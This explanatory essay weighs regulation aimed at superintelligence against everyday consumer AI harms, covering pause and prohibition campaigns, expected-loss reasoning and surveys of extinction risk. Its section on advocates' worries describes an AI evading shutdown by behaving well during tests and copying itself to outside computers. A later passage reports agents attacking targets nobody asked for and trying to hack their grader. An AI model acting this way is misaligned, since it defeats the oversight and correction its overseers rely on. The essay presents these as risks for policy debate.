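# Why some advocates want AI regulation to target superintelligence before everyday consumer harms

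## Superintelligence and the two kinds of AI regulation

A law that fines a company when its chatbot harms a child is a *use rule*. Use rules govern how a company sells an AI product or what people do with it. The penalty comes after the product exists and, in this example, after a child has been harmed. A law that forbids anyone to train an AI model above a set level of capability is a *development rule*. It limits what a company may build at all, so a company can break it before selling anything or hurting anyone.

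Bans on sexual deepfakes, limits on automated hiring and safety requirements for children's chatbots are use rules. Together with laws on fraud, discrimination and privacy, they form the everyday consumer protections, which guard individuals against familiar harms. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early worked example of a development rule. Under this draft, states would agree not to develop any AI system beyond a "Moratorium Threshold" of computing power, and to impose regulations at a separate "Danger Threshold". The draft borrows principles from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty of 1968 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which restrict what states may make or acquire, whether or not an attack has occurred.

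The draft uses computing power as its measure. This is practical because a developer can estimate how many arithmetic operations training will take before there is a model whose abilities can be tested. That number is the model's *training compute*, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A *compute threshold* is a level of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition begins.

Some campaigners, researchers and legislators want lawmakers to consider a ban on training superintelligence, or a similar measure, before they consider fines for everyday consumer harms. Their reasons depend on superintelligence, which nobody has yet shown to exist.

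### What advocates mean by superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the usual definition of the term, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Campaigners use slightly different wordings. The *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from new technology, refers to systems that would significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release about the statement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), set a lower bar, at "most" cognitive tasks. A system that beat every human at 60 tasks out of 100 and lost at the other 40 would count as superintelligent under the press release, but not under the statement or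 Bostrom's definition. This difference hardly matters in a petition, but in a statute it could decide which companies are breaking the law.

A few more terms recur in the debate. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model when the company OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it no longer is. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which could then do the next round of research faster. *Extinction risk* is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans, while *existential risk* also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

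Advocates worry that people could lose control of a superintelligent system. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting it repeatedly until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. A system can therefore score well while having learned to pursue something other than what its makers wanted. In a weak system this is a nuisance, because people can notice the odd behaviour, switch the system off and train it again. That remedy requires people to spot the problem while they can still act on it, and they might not manage this if the system plans, persuades and writes software far better than they do. A shutdown or retraining would get in the way of almost any goal, so a very good planner would probably find ways to prevent one, such as behaving well during tests or copying itself onto computers its makers do not run. This could happen even if the system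 were neither malicious nor conscious. If such a plan worked, people would have no second chance to fix the mistake, and advocates see this as the difference between superintelligence and a defective product.

### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

The first mass demand for a development rule came in March 2023, a week after GPT-4 appeared. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter also asked for independent audits before training and for governments to track large pools of computing power. More than 30,000 people signed, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk, but the laboratories carried on training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a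 pause was needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had warned about superintelligence for two decades, objected that the pause should be indefinite, because he thought alignment might take several decades to solve.

Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize). Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who led companies building the technology, also signed. The statement focused more on extinction than the March letter had, but its demands were much softer because it called for no particular law. That probably helps explain how company leaders could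 sign it and go on training larger models.

The Statement on Superintelligence joined the two: it mentioned extinction in its preamble and made a specific legal demand. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its launch on 22 October 2025. The text calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", and it sets two conditions that must both hold before anyone lifts the prohibition:

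1. Scientists must have reached a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".
2. The public must be behind it: the statement asks for "strong public buy-in".

The restriction proposed in the March 2023 letter could have ended simply because time had passed. Under the 2025 statement, waiting is not enough, and the burden of proof falls on those who want to build superintelligence. But the statement does not specify who would certify a consensus or how much public support counts as strong. Russell, who signed it, denied in the press release that this was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His description fits poorly with the word "prohibition", but it does fit the structure of the demand, which is similar to the rule that a company may not sell a new medicine until regulators have accepted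 the evidence.

The statement's backers included Hinton, Bengio, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Eleven months after the launch, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

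### Slowing, pausing and prohibiting

Politicians often combine several demands. In a November 2026 post quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called in one sentence for Congress to rein in the leading laboratories, "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence. These are separate policies, and some people who want to slow AI down firmly reject a pause.

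In the summer of 2026, many industry insiders came to favor slowing AI development. On its first day, the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" had signatures from 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The total soon passed 1,200. The signatories asked Washington to support international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the letter calls for neither a stop nor a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the newsletter writer thezvi endorsed the request and read it as preparation for later coordination, not as a call to change the pace now. The letter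 thus asks for the means to slow development without saying when to use them. Fortune (2026) found its language careful and slightly vague, perhaps as a concession to the political climate.

People inside the companies are asking Washington for this instead of slowing down on their own because their labs face a prisoner's dilemma, according to the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, every party would do better if all held back, but each does worse by holding back alone. A laboratory that slows by itself loses customers and influence to its rivals, and AI development continues anyway. The letter makes the same point about countries.

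AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more exactly as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction produce AIs above a specified capability level. Pacing in this sense affects when such AIs are built, but does not by itself permanently ban any of them.

The fullest statement of the slowing position comes from Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of September, gave two reasons for his change of mind. He believed that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. And he was alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. His plan has three steps:

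1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators ongoing access of the kind its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies seek coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

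Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Altman agreed the industry needed to pace the frontier. Amodei thinks the 2023 pause proposal made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

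In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a follow-up from November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because, in his view, authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build AI safely. Yet the legislation he outlines includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", along with risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. A legal speed limit on AI research is a development rule. Someone can therefore oppose both a pause and a ban and still want the law to regulate AI research before there is a product.

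In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi identifies a gap in this position. The fear that an authoritarian state will get ahead is an objection to one country pausing alone, and it has much less force against a pause that binds every relevant country. Amodei does not say whether he would want a pause on those terms. His answer would show whether he differs from the pause movement about what is achievable or about how dangerous the technology is.

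The Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded the PauseAI movement in Utrecht in May 2023. In the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) asked for a temporary halt to the training of any system stronger than GPT-4, until people know how to make such systems safe and "keep them under democratic control". Today's frontier models are all well beyond GPT-4, so the proposal, taken literally, would stop all training at the frontier. PauseAI wants individual countries, above all the United States, to act immediately. But it accepts that no country or company will give up its competitive position for long unless the others do the same, so it also seeks a global pause overseen by an international agency. Hundreds marched through London with Pause AI UK in November 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, and one of them wanted an "immediate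 moratorium" on training the larger systems.

The Future of Life Institute now seeks a prohibition, as do ControlAI, a campaign group that lobbies legislators, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed treaty, argues that a superintelligence built anywhere threatens people everywhere, so the agreement has to cover the whole world. It adds that alignment might need a lot of time, while some rival plans would provide only a couple of months. MIRI has since drafted an international agreement modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. In November 2026 about 150 protesters outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters called for a treaty between the United States and China to the same end. enikos.gr's *Stop The AI Race* quoted one of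 them, a former software engineer, who said that if only Anthropic slows down OpenAI takes the lead, and if only the United States slows down China does. He describes the same prisoner's dilemma as the insiders, but concludes that only a treaty will work.

Pausing AI development and prohibiting superintelligence are more similar than they sound. The institute's prohibition has conditions for lifting it, and MIRI's agreement would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, rather than outlaw it forever. They differ in what they forbid. A pause stops companies from developing the next, more capable model, while a prohibition on superintelligence would in principle let them keep improving their models up to that point. In practice, nobody knows how to tell in advance which training run would produce superintelligence, which pushes advocates of prohibition towards halting development some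 way short of it. The treaty talk describes its aim as a pause.

### Where consumer protection fits

Many of these advocates also support consumer protections. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the parents' group Parents RISE! and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. In the text published by the Future of Life Institute, the principles include "No Superintelligence Race" as well as headings on protecting the human experience and on the accountability of AI companies. At the declaration's launch, the institute's head, Anthony Aguirre, began by saying that AI companies had rushed out systems "which have harmed children and ruined lives" (Hardin, 2026). The institute is also working with state agencies in Florida on a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI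 companion apps.

The same mixture appears in Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a pledge led by online video creators. Its signatories call for "a global slowdown through international agreements", and the Center for AI Safety will deliver their names to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The signature page also lists scams, deepfakes and children growing up under algorithms their parents didn't choose. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, made a similar argument in 2023, when he responded to critics who said the extinction statement distracted from present harms by saying that societies "can manage multiple risks at once". Amodei likewise wants frontier regulation in addition to existing product liability, with neither replacing the other.

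Supporters disagree over which kind of regulation should come first, but this shows only when they have to give something up. Legislators have limited time, and they bargain. In the United States, they can bargain over federal preemption, under which a national law stops states from making their own. thezvi would accept some preemption on content labelling, deepfakes and child safety, but none on frontier models, where he wants states free to go further. Someone who ranked everyday harms first would instead accept some preemption on frontier models to keep state laws on those harms.

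## Whether the risk of extinction outweighs everyday harms

Anyone who would give up state laws on deepfakes to keep strong laws on frontier models must think the frontier laws are worth more. The usual reason is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human extinction would destroy more than any other harm that AI could cause.
2. The probability that AI causes extinction is not negligible.
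3. Regulation can lower that probability.
4. So regulation against extinction should come before regulation against everyday harms.

Some advocates argue that extinction would be so great a loss that the risk of it is enough, by itself, to put superintelligence ahead of everyday harms. This argument doesn't depend on extinction being likely, because a small chance of an enormous loss can still be a large *expected loss* (the probability multiplied by the size of the loss).

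Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills all 8.3 billion people alive. The expected loss is 83 million deaths. A rule that cut the chance by a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%, would save 8.3 million lives in expectation, and this counts nobody who is not yet born. The result changes in proportion to the probability:

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Lives saved in expectation by cutting the chance by a tenth |
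|---|---|---|
| 5% | 415 million | 41.5 million |
| 1% | 83 million | 8.3 million |
| 0.1% | 8.3 million | 830,000 |
| 1 in a million | 8,300 | 830 |

If the chance of extinction were one in a million, an ordinary safety law could easily do more good than regulation aimed at superintelligence. The second premise therefore requires a probability well above that, though the expected harm would still be large at a probability far below 1%.

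The calculation also depends heavily on the third premise. If a consumer law would certainly save 1,000 lives, a law on superintelligence has to lower the chance of extinction by only about one in 8.3 million to do as much good. But nobody can observe a change that small, and a badly designed law might raise the chance instead, for example by slowing careful developers but not careless ones. Stressing how terrible extinction would be doesn't address doubts about whether a law would work.

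Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the size of a problem doesn't by itself determine when a legislature should deal with it. If a deepfake bill needs one more week of work and a superintelligence treaty has no chance this year, the legislature should spend the week on the deepfake bill, even though extinction is far worse. The argument also requires the premise that an hour of legislative work reduces the expected loss more when spent on superintelligence, which depends partly on the chance that a law passes.

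### Counting people who are not yet born

Some advocates think 83 million deaths greatly understates the loss, because extinction would kill everyone alive and also prevent all later generations from existing. Bostrom (2013) argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that, on many theories of value, even fairly small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value.

The second group could be very large. If humanity lasted another million years at its present size, with lives of 80 years, about 100 trillion more people would live. Lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would then be worth about 100 billion lives instead of 8.3 million. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), a paper on decision theory, uses a much higher estimate from Bostrom, 10^52 future lives, as a test case. With numbers like these, lowering the risk of extinction would outweigh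 any consumer protection, as well as hospitals, schools and most of what governments do.

That consequence is one reason some people who want more spending on catastrophic risks leave future generations out of their case. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley describe two problems with *longtermism*, the view that how the long-term future goes should weigh heavily in decisions now. First, many people reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. A person who is never conceived does not suffer or miss anything, so it is hard to say whom the loss harms. Second, longtermism would justify policies so extreme that voters would remove a government that adopted them. Such a government might cut pensions and medical care to pay scientists large salaries to stop working on slightly risky technologies,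 or to build underground colonies whose residents could never leave.

### Cost-benefit analysis for people alive now

Shulman and Thornley propose using the method that American agencies apply to road safety and pollution. An agency estimates how much people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, then scales this up to the *value of a statistical life*. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

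They take most of their risk estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord. Over the next hundred years, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the chance of full-scale nuclear war at 5%. Combining these and spreading them evenly over the century gives a risk of about 1.85% per decade of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Ord's figure for AI alone is about 1% per decade, close to the example above.

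They then assess a package of precautions, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation has four steps:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 5/9 of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
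3. At the lowest official value of $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost, even with cautious inputs. About 80% of the American life-years saved would go to people already alive, so the package is still worth $517 billion if unborn Americans are excluded. With the assumptions the paper describes as more reasonable (a 0.5-point reduction, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

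The least certain input is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge set of worlds that fit our present evidence and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This is plausible, but it is a judgement, and they admit that a full defence would need more detail. The package also has little to do with banning superintelligence. Most of the money goes on things like vaccines, protective equipment and monitoring for pathogens, while AI safety and governance get up to $10 billion. Nothing in the package stops a company from training a model. Shulman and Thornley count very cautious regulation of technology among the burdens that a longtermist government would impose on living people. An advocate of prohibition can use their method, but would have to include the burdens of a ban, such as possible delays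 to medicines and consumer goods.

Jones (2025), a Stanford economist, applied similar reasoning to AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He began with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its economic output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If Americans value a life at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each of them, which is more than the country's annual output per person.

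His model has a person dividing their income between consumption and lowering a one-time risk of extinction. If *s* is the share of income that goes on safety, the best choice satisfies:

s / (1 − s) = (effectiveness of spending) × (extinction risk) × (value of remaining life)

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years' worth for an average American. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a 1% risk, multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. So it could be worth spending about 1.8% of national income on safety, even if that spending works poorly.

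The full model gives larger numbers. In its baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one full year's national income would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for ten years, which would still leave a risk of 0.67%. Jones was unsure of his inputs, so he ran 10 million simulations that varied them, with the risk anywhere from zero to 2%. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of national income and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. These figures give no weight to future generations. With modest concern for them, the average rises to 18.4%.

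But in a third of the runs, the best choice was to spend nothing. This happens when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. If the baseline risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, with everything else unchanged, the best amount to spend is zero. A 0.1% risk still meant 8.3 million deaths in the simple expected-loss sum, but Jones also considers how much the spending reduces the risk, and at 0.1% even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety.

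His question also differs from the one facing a legislature considering a ban. Jones assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much to spend on making it safer. In earlier work he asked how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth, and found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. A superintelligence that cured diseases would save some of the same lives that advocates want to protect. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a paper from 2000, discusses the general criticism that weighing an activity's dangers without its benefits leads to too much caution, and calls it "partially fair". The criticism also seems fair when applied to the expected-loss argument, at least until someone adds the benefits that a ban would delay.

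Governments may spend too little on preventing extinction even when the calculation clearly favours spending more. One economic explanation, from *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), is that people discount a future benefit more heavily when they might not survive to enjoy it. A higher risk of extinction therefore makes every long-term investment less attractive, including investments in reducing that risk. The paper suggests binding international arrangements, including coordination on AI safety, as a remedy.

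### What researchers say the probability is

In Jones's baseline, the best level of spending is enormous if the probability of extinction is 1% and zero if it is 0.1%. Nobody can work out that probability from past cases, so researchers have asked people who build AI to estimate it.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One of its questions about the worst outcomes told respondents to suppose that AI could outperform humans at all tasks, and asked for the chance that the outcome would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". MIRI's treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), reports that 38% of respondents gave at least 10%. The news site DailyAI reported that this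 share ranged from 37.8% to 51.4% across four versions of the question. The median was 5% or 10% depending on the version, and Jones notes that the averages were above 10%. Averages that far above a 5% median mean that some respondents gave very high numbers. A 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, which asked about extinction or the "permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, also had a median of 5%.

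These figures have several weaknesses:

- **Wording.** The questions did not ask only about extinction. A respondent might count a future in which people survive without power as "extremely bad", so a 5% answer does not translate directly into 5% of 8.3 billion deaths.
- **Framing.** A change of question was enough to double the median. Shulman and Thornley cite the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who noted that answers to a previous survey were implausibly sensitive to small changes in phrasing.
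- **Selection.** People who publish at AI conferences know how to build models, which doesn't make them good at forecasting wars, laws or the behaviour of machines that do not exist yet. Their careers may also bias them, though it's unclear which way. Someone who chose the field may be more likely to believe in very powerful AI, and less likely to think their own work could be deadly.
- **Non-response.** The people who answered were a minority of those invited. If worried researchers were keener to reply, the median is too high, and if they were less keen it is too low.

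Katja Grace, who led the surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate how robust the method is. Asking about the same topic in several ways helps, since a single odd wording can't produce the whole result, but it can't show whether AI researchers are good at this kind of prediction.

Individual estimates are often higher. Ord's 10% for the century is the product of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that it then leads to an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the risk above 10% by 2070. Scher and colleagues quote Bengio, who in 2023 gave a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Amodei, who gave a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". These estimates cover different events and time frames, and most of the people who gave them became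 prominent in this debate because they were worried.

Forecasters consider smaller disasters more likely than extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel in May and June 2026 whether AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median forecast was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction). Someone misusing today's kind of AI could bring about such an event, so these forecasts don't clearly favour putting either superintelligence or everyday harms first.

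The surveys are good evidence that a large share of AI researchers consider extinction or something comparable a real possibility, but they don't establish whether the right number is 5% or 0.5%, or how much any law would lower the risk. Scher and colleagues argue that the precise number matters little because governments already require strict precautions, in the nuclear industry and elsewhere, against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. This is a good reply to someone who accepts those precautions and calls a 5% risk of extinction too small to regulate, but a weaker one to someone who thinks the 5% figure is meaningless.

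### Whether the numbers mean anything

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns for accountability in AI, accuses longtermists of "false precision" in its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). It argues that expected-value reasoning works best with frequencies observed over repeated trials, as with coin flips. The probability of an AI catastrophe is a personal judgement about something that has never happened. Multiplying it by the world's population of 8.3 billion gives a number that politicians may mistake for a measurement. An official who reads "83 million expected deaths" next to a report on biased hiring software may not notice that the death estimate came from a poll, while the report was based on evidence.

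Advocates reply that governments have to rely on this kind of judgement when they face new dangers. Nobody has observed a series of nuclear wars either, but analysts can draw on near-misses, models and trends when frequencies are missing. Shulman and Thornley cite one estimate that puts the annual risk of a particular kind of US–Russian nuclear war at anywhere from 0.02% to 0.5%, and few people conclude that governments should ignore nuclear war because the range is so wide. The comparison is imperfect, since nuclear weapons already exist and Shulman and Thornley themselves call their AI estimates "the most speculative" of the three.

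In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio compares the surveys to economists' long-term predictions, which can be useful but are not enough to drive policy alone. His main argument, which does not rely on invented numbers, is that companies are trying to build systems smarter than people and nobody knows how to make such systems behave as intended. He adds that, with stakes this high, people should want very strong evidence before deciding there is nothing to worry about.

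Legislators who set aside the numerical estimate still have to judge how likely extinction is. One who puts the consumer bill first because the estimate is too uncertain is implicitly treating the probability as low, while one who puts superintelligence first is treating it as high. Loi and colleagues are right that the third decimal place of such an estimate is worthless, and often the first digit is too. That is a reason to test a policy over a wide range of probabilities, as Jones did, and to distrust any argument that works at only one of them.

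### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Another objection is that the numbers, even if they mean something, can justify anything. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accuse advocates of applying Pascal's wager to AI. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a small chance of hell is too terrible to risk. By the same reasoning, if extinction is an infinite loss, any probability above zero makes the expected loss infinite, and no other problem can matter more. Richards and colleagues ask why someone who accepts this doesn't also want to bomb data centres and outlaw the chips that AI runs on.

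Some writers treat extinction as an infinite loss. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues that ruin differs in kind from ordinary damage because nothing recovers from it. Destroying everything is worse than ten times the destruction of a tenth of everything, so the usual weighing of harms and benefits doesn't work. This is partly right, since extinction, unlike other disasters, leaves no survivors to rebuild. But the paper applies this reasoning to genetically modified organisms, and an imaginative person could apply it to most new technologies. If superintelligence might save humanity from a future pandemic or asteroid, forbidding it also carries some chance of an infinite loss, and weighing one infinite loss against another gives no answer.

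The advocates' best reply is that their argument doesn't need infinite losses. Bengio says this plainly, and says that a 5% probability is "not Pascal's wager territory". The worked example needs only a finite number of deaths. Decision theory gives some support too. *Exceeding Expectations* compares an option that certainly saves one life with a long shot that has a tiny chance of making an astronomical number of future lives possible. The long shot can *stochastically dominate* the sure thing, which means that it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels. This can happen because the chooser is already very uncertain about how much value the rest of the world contains. Below some probability of success, the long shot can't dominate however many lives it could make possible, but *Exceeding Expectations* estimates that this threshold is probably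 no higher than one in a billion. A law that cut a 1% risk of extinction by a tenth would have a one in 1,000 chance of preventing extinction, which is a million times that threshold.

An individual campaigner has a much smaller chance of making the difference, because one person rarely decides whether a law passes. If a whole campaign raised the chance of passing such a law by one percentage point, it would still save 83,000 lives in expectation, but a single volunteer might account for only a millionth of the campaign. Pascal's wager is therefore a more serious worry for someone choosing a cause than for a parliament choosing a law.

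Richards and colleagues also have an argument that doesn't depend on infinity. They think extinction by a rogue superintelligence is extremely unlikely, because AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. A superintelligence would have reason to keep people alive, at least until machines had taken over mining, shipping, chip-making and power generation. Each step towards such an economy would give people a chance to notice the danger and intervene. They compare AI to an asteroid strike, which could also end humanity and which governments spend little on.

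Bengio answers that AI as good as the best human researchers could speed up robotics, along with other fields, so the checkpoints might pass quickly. He also worries about engineered diseases, which don't require an army of robots. A system that still needed people to run the power stations would have a reason to wait before releasing such a disease. The dependence that Richards and colleagues describe could therefore delay a catastrophe without preventing it, and how much safety this adds depends on how long the delay lasts and whether governments use it. The asteroid comparison is weak for a different reason: astronomers can count past impacts and look for objects on their way here, so they have good reason to think a strike soon is improbable, but nobody has comparable evidence about superintelligence.

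### People whom AI is already harming

Some critics would reject the dominance argument even if they accepted every number in it, because they don't think a government should add up harms in this way.

In one hypothetical case, a girl's classmates will certainly make sexual deepfakes of her unless a law stops them, while a different law would lower everyone's risk of death from AI by 0.1 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $10,000 to each person, and many people would give more than $10,000 to be spared what will happen to the girl. So her claim may well be stronger than any other individual's. The other claims outweigh hers only if we add all 8.3 billion of them together, and plenty of moral theories don't allow this. Loi and colleagues argue that benefits elsewhere can't simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. They also argue that dignity and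 justice count for too little in longtermists' calculations because they are hard to quantify, which doesn't make them less important.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, trace part of the conflict to a difference in values. Researchers worried about extinction tend to be utilitarian and want to protect the greatest number of people, including future ones. Those who study bias and discrimination tend to be egalitarian or *prioritarian*, which means giving extra weight to people who are worse off. One critic quoted in the paper argued that AI would probably hurt everyone else before it hurt the privileged. Bristow and colleagues also warn that the two camps are partly a caricature, and that many people hold views from both.

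Advocates can answer in the critics' own terms. Extinction would also kill the girl in the example and everyone else AI has already harmed. Bengio says that people's future well-being and their ability to control their future are human rights that need defending. Advocates can also base the case for a development rule on rights, since a company that takes even a small chance of killing everyone imposes that risk on billions of people who never agreed to it. If rights do not give way to benefits elsewhere, the company can't justify that risk by the diseases its AI may cure. These arguments show that a legislature has a duty to both groups, but not which duty it should meet first. A prioritarian can still say that those already suffering should not have to wait.

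*Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), from the Washington think tank Brookings, put urgent harms first mainly for practical reasons. It took the danger of misaligned superintelligence seriously and said that developing such systems before researchers make progress on alignment "seems to be extremely risky". But governments and researchers have limited resources, and as of July 2025 the paper saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary human technician. It concluded that there was "plenty of time".

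This part of the case is weaker now. Fourteen months later, Amodei changed his mind about slowing down, largely because AI was helping to build its successors. He runs a company that sells AI, so his testimony isn't neutral, but the claim that there is plenty of time now needs a new defence. The point about limited resources still holds. Richards and colleagues argue more fully that governments pass a limited number of laws each year, and that rules designed for superintelligence may work poorly for other problems, or even get in the way. For example, limits on publishing powerful models might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but they could also make AI companies less transparent and strengthen monopolies.

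Bengio replies that nobody asks climate campaigners to keep quiet for the sake of child labourers. He writes that people worried about either kind of harm want governments to oversee AI, and that their quarrels help the companies that want no oversight. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of distraction, which researchers have since tested by experiment. His reply is less useful to a legislator negotiating preemption, who may have to give up one protection to get another.

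The AlgorithmWatch paper says more about what should come first. Loi and colleagues want assessments of how AI systems affect fundamental rights, investigations of discrimination and working conditions, and a say for the communities concerned. They don't dismiss long-term risks, but they reject making superintelligence the sole focus. They make two further charges against the people who do focus on it:

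- Talk of superintelligence treats the technology as inevitable, when it should be one outcome that policy can promote or avoid.
- Companies like to discuss extinction because, unlike liability for present harms, it doesn't threaten their business.

Both charges have some merit against company leaders who warn about superintelligence while racing to build it, but they mostly don't apply to the campaign for a prohibition. People who ask for a ban are saying that the technology is avoidable, and a ban on the next generation of models would threaten the companies' business much more than a fine for a biased hiring tool would.

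The surveys also contain some evidence for the present-harms camp. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, more researchers were worried about deepfakes than about any other scenario (86%, according to DailyAI), and more than 70% were concerned about the manipulation of public opinion. Advocates who cite the survey's median for extinction therefore have to acknowledge that the same researchers also worried about everyday harms. But more people can worry about a common harm than about a rare one without thinking the common harm is worse.

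### Existential risk from ordinary harms

The dominance argument assumes that existential risk and everyday harm are separate problems. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh challenged this in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). She calls the familiar scenario, in which a superintelligence seizes control, a *decisive* risk. An *accumulative* risk requires no superintelligence and builds up through smaller harms that interact. Manipulation, surveillance, insecure software and economic disruption could each weaken a society's institutions without destroying them. Eventually a shock that a healthy society would have survived, such as a war or a large cyberattack, could cause an irreversible collapse.

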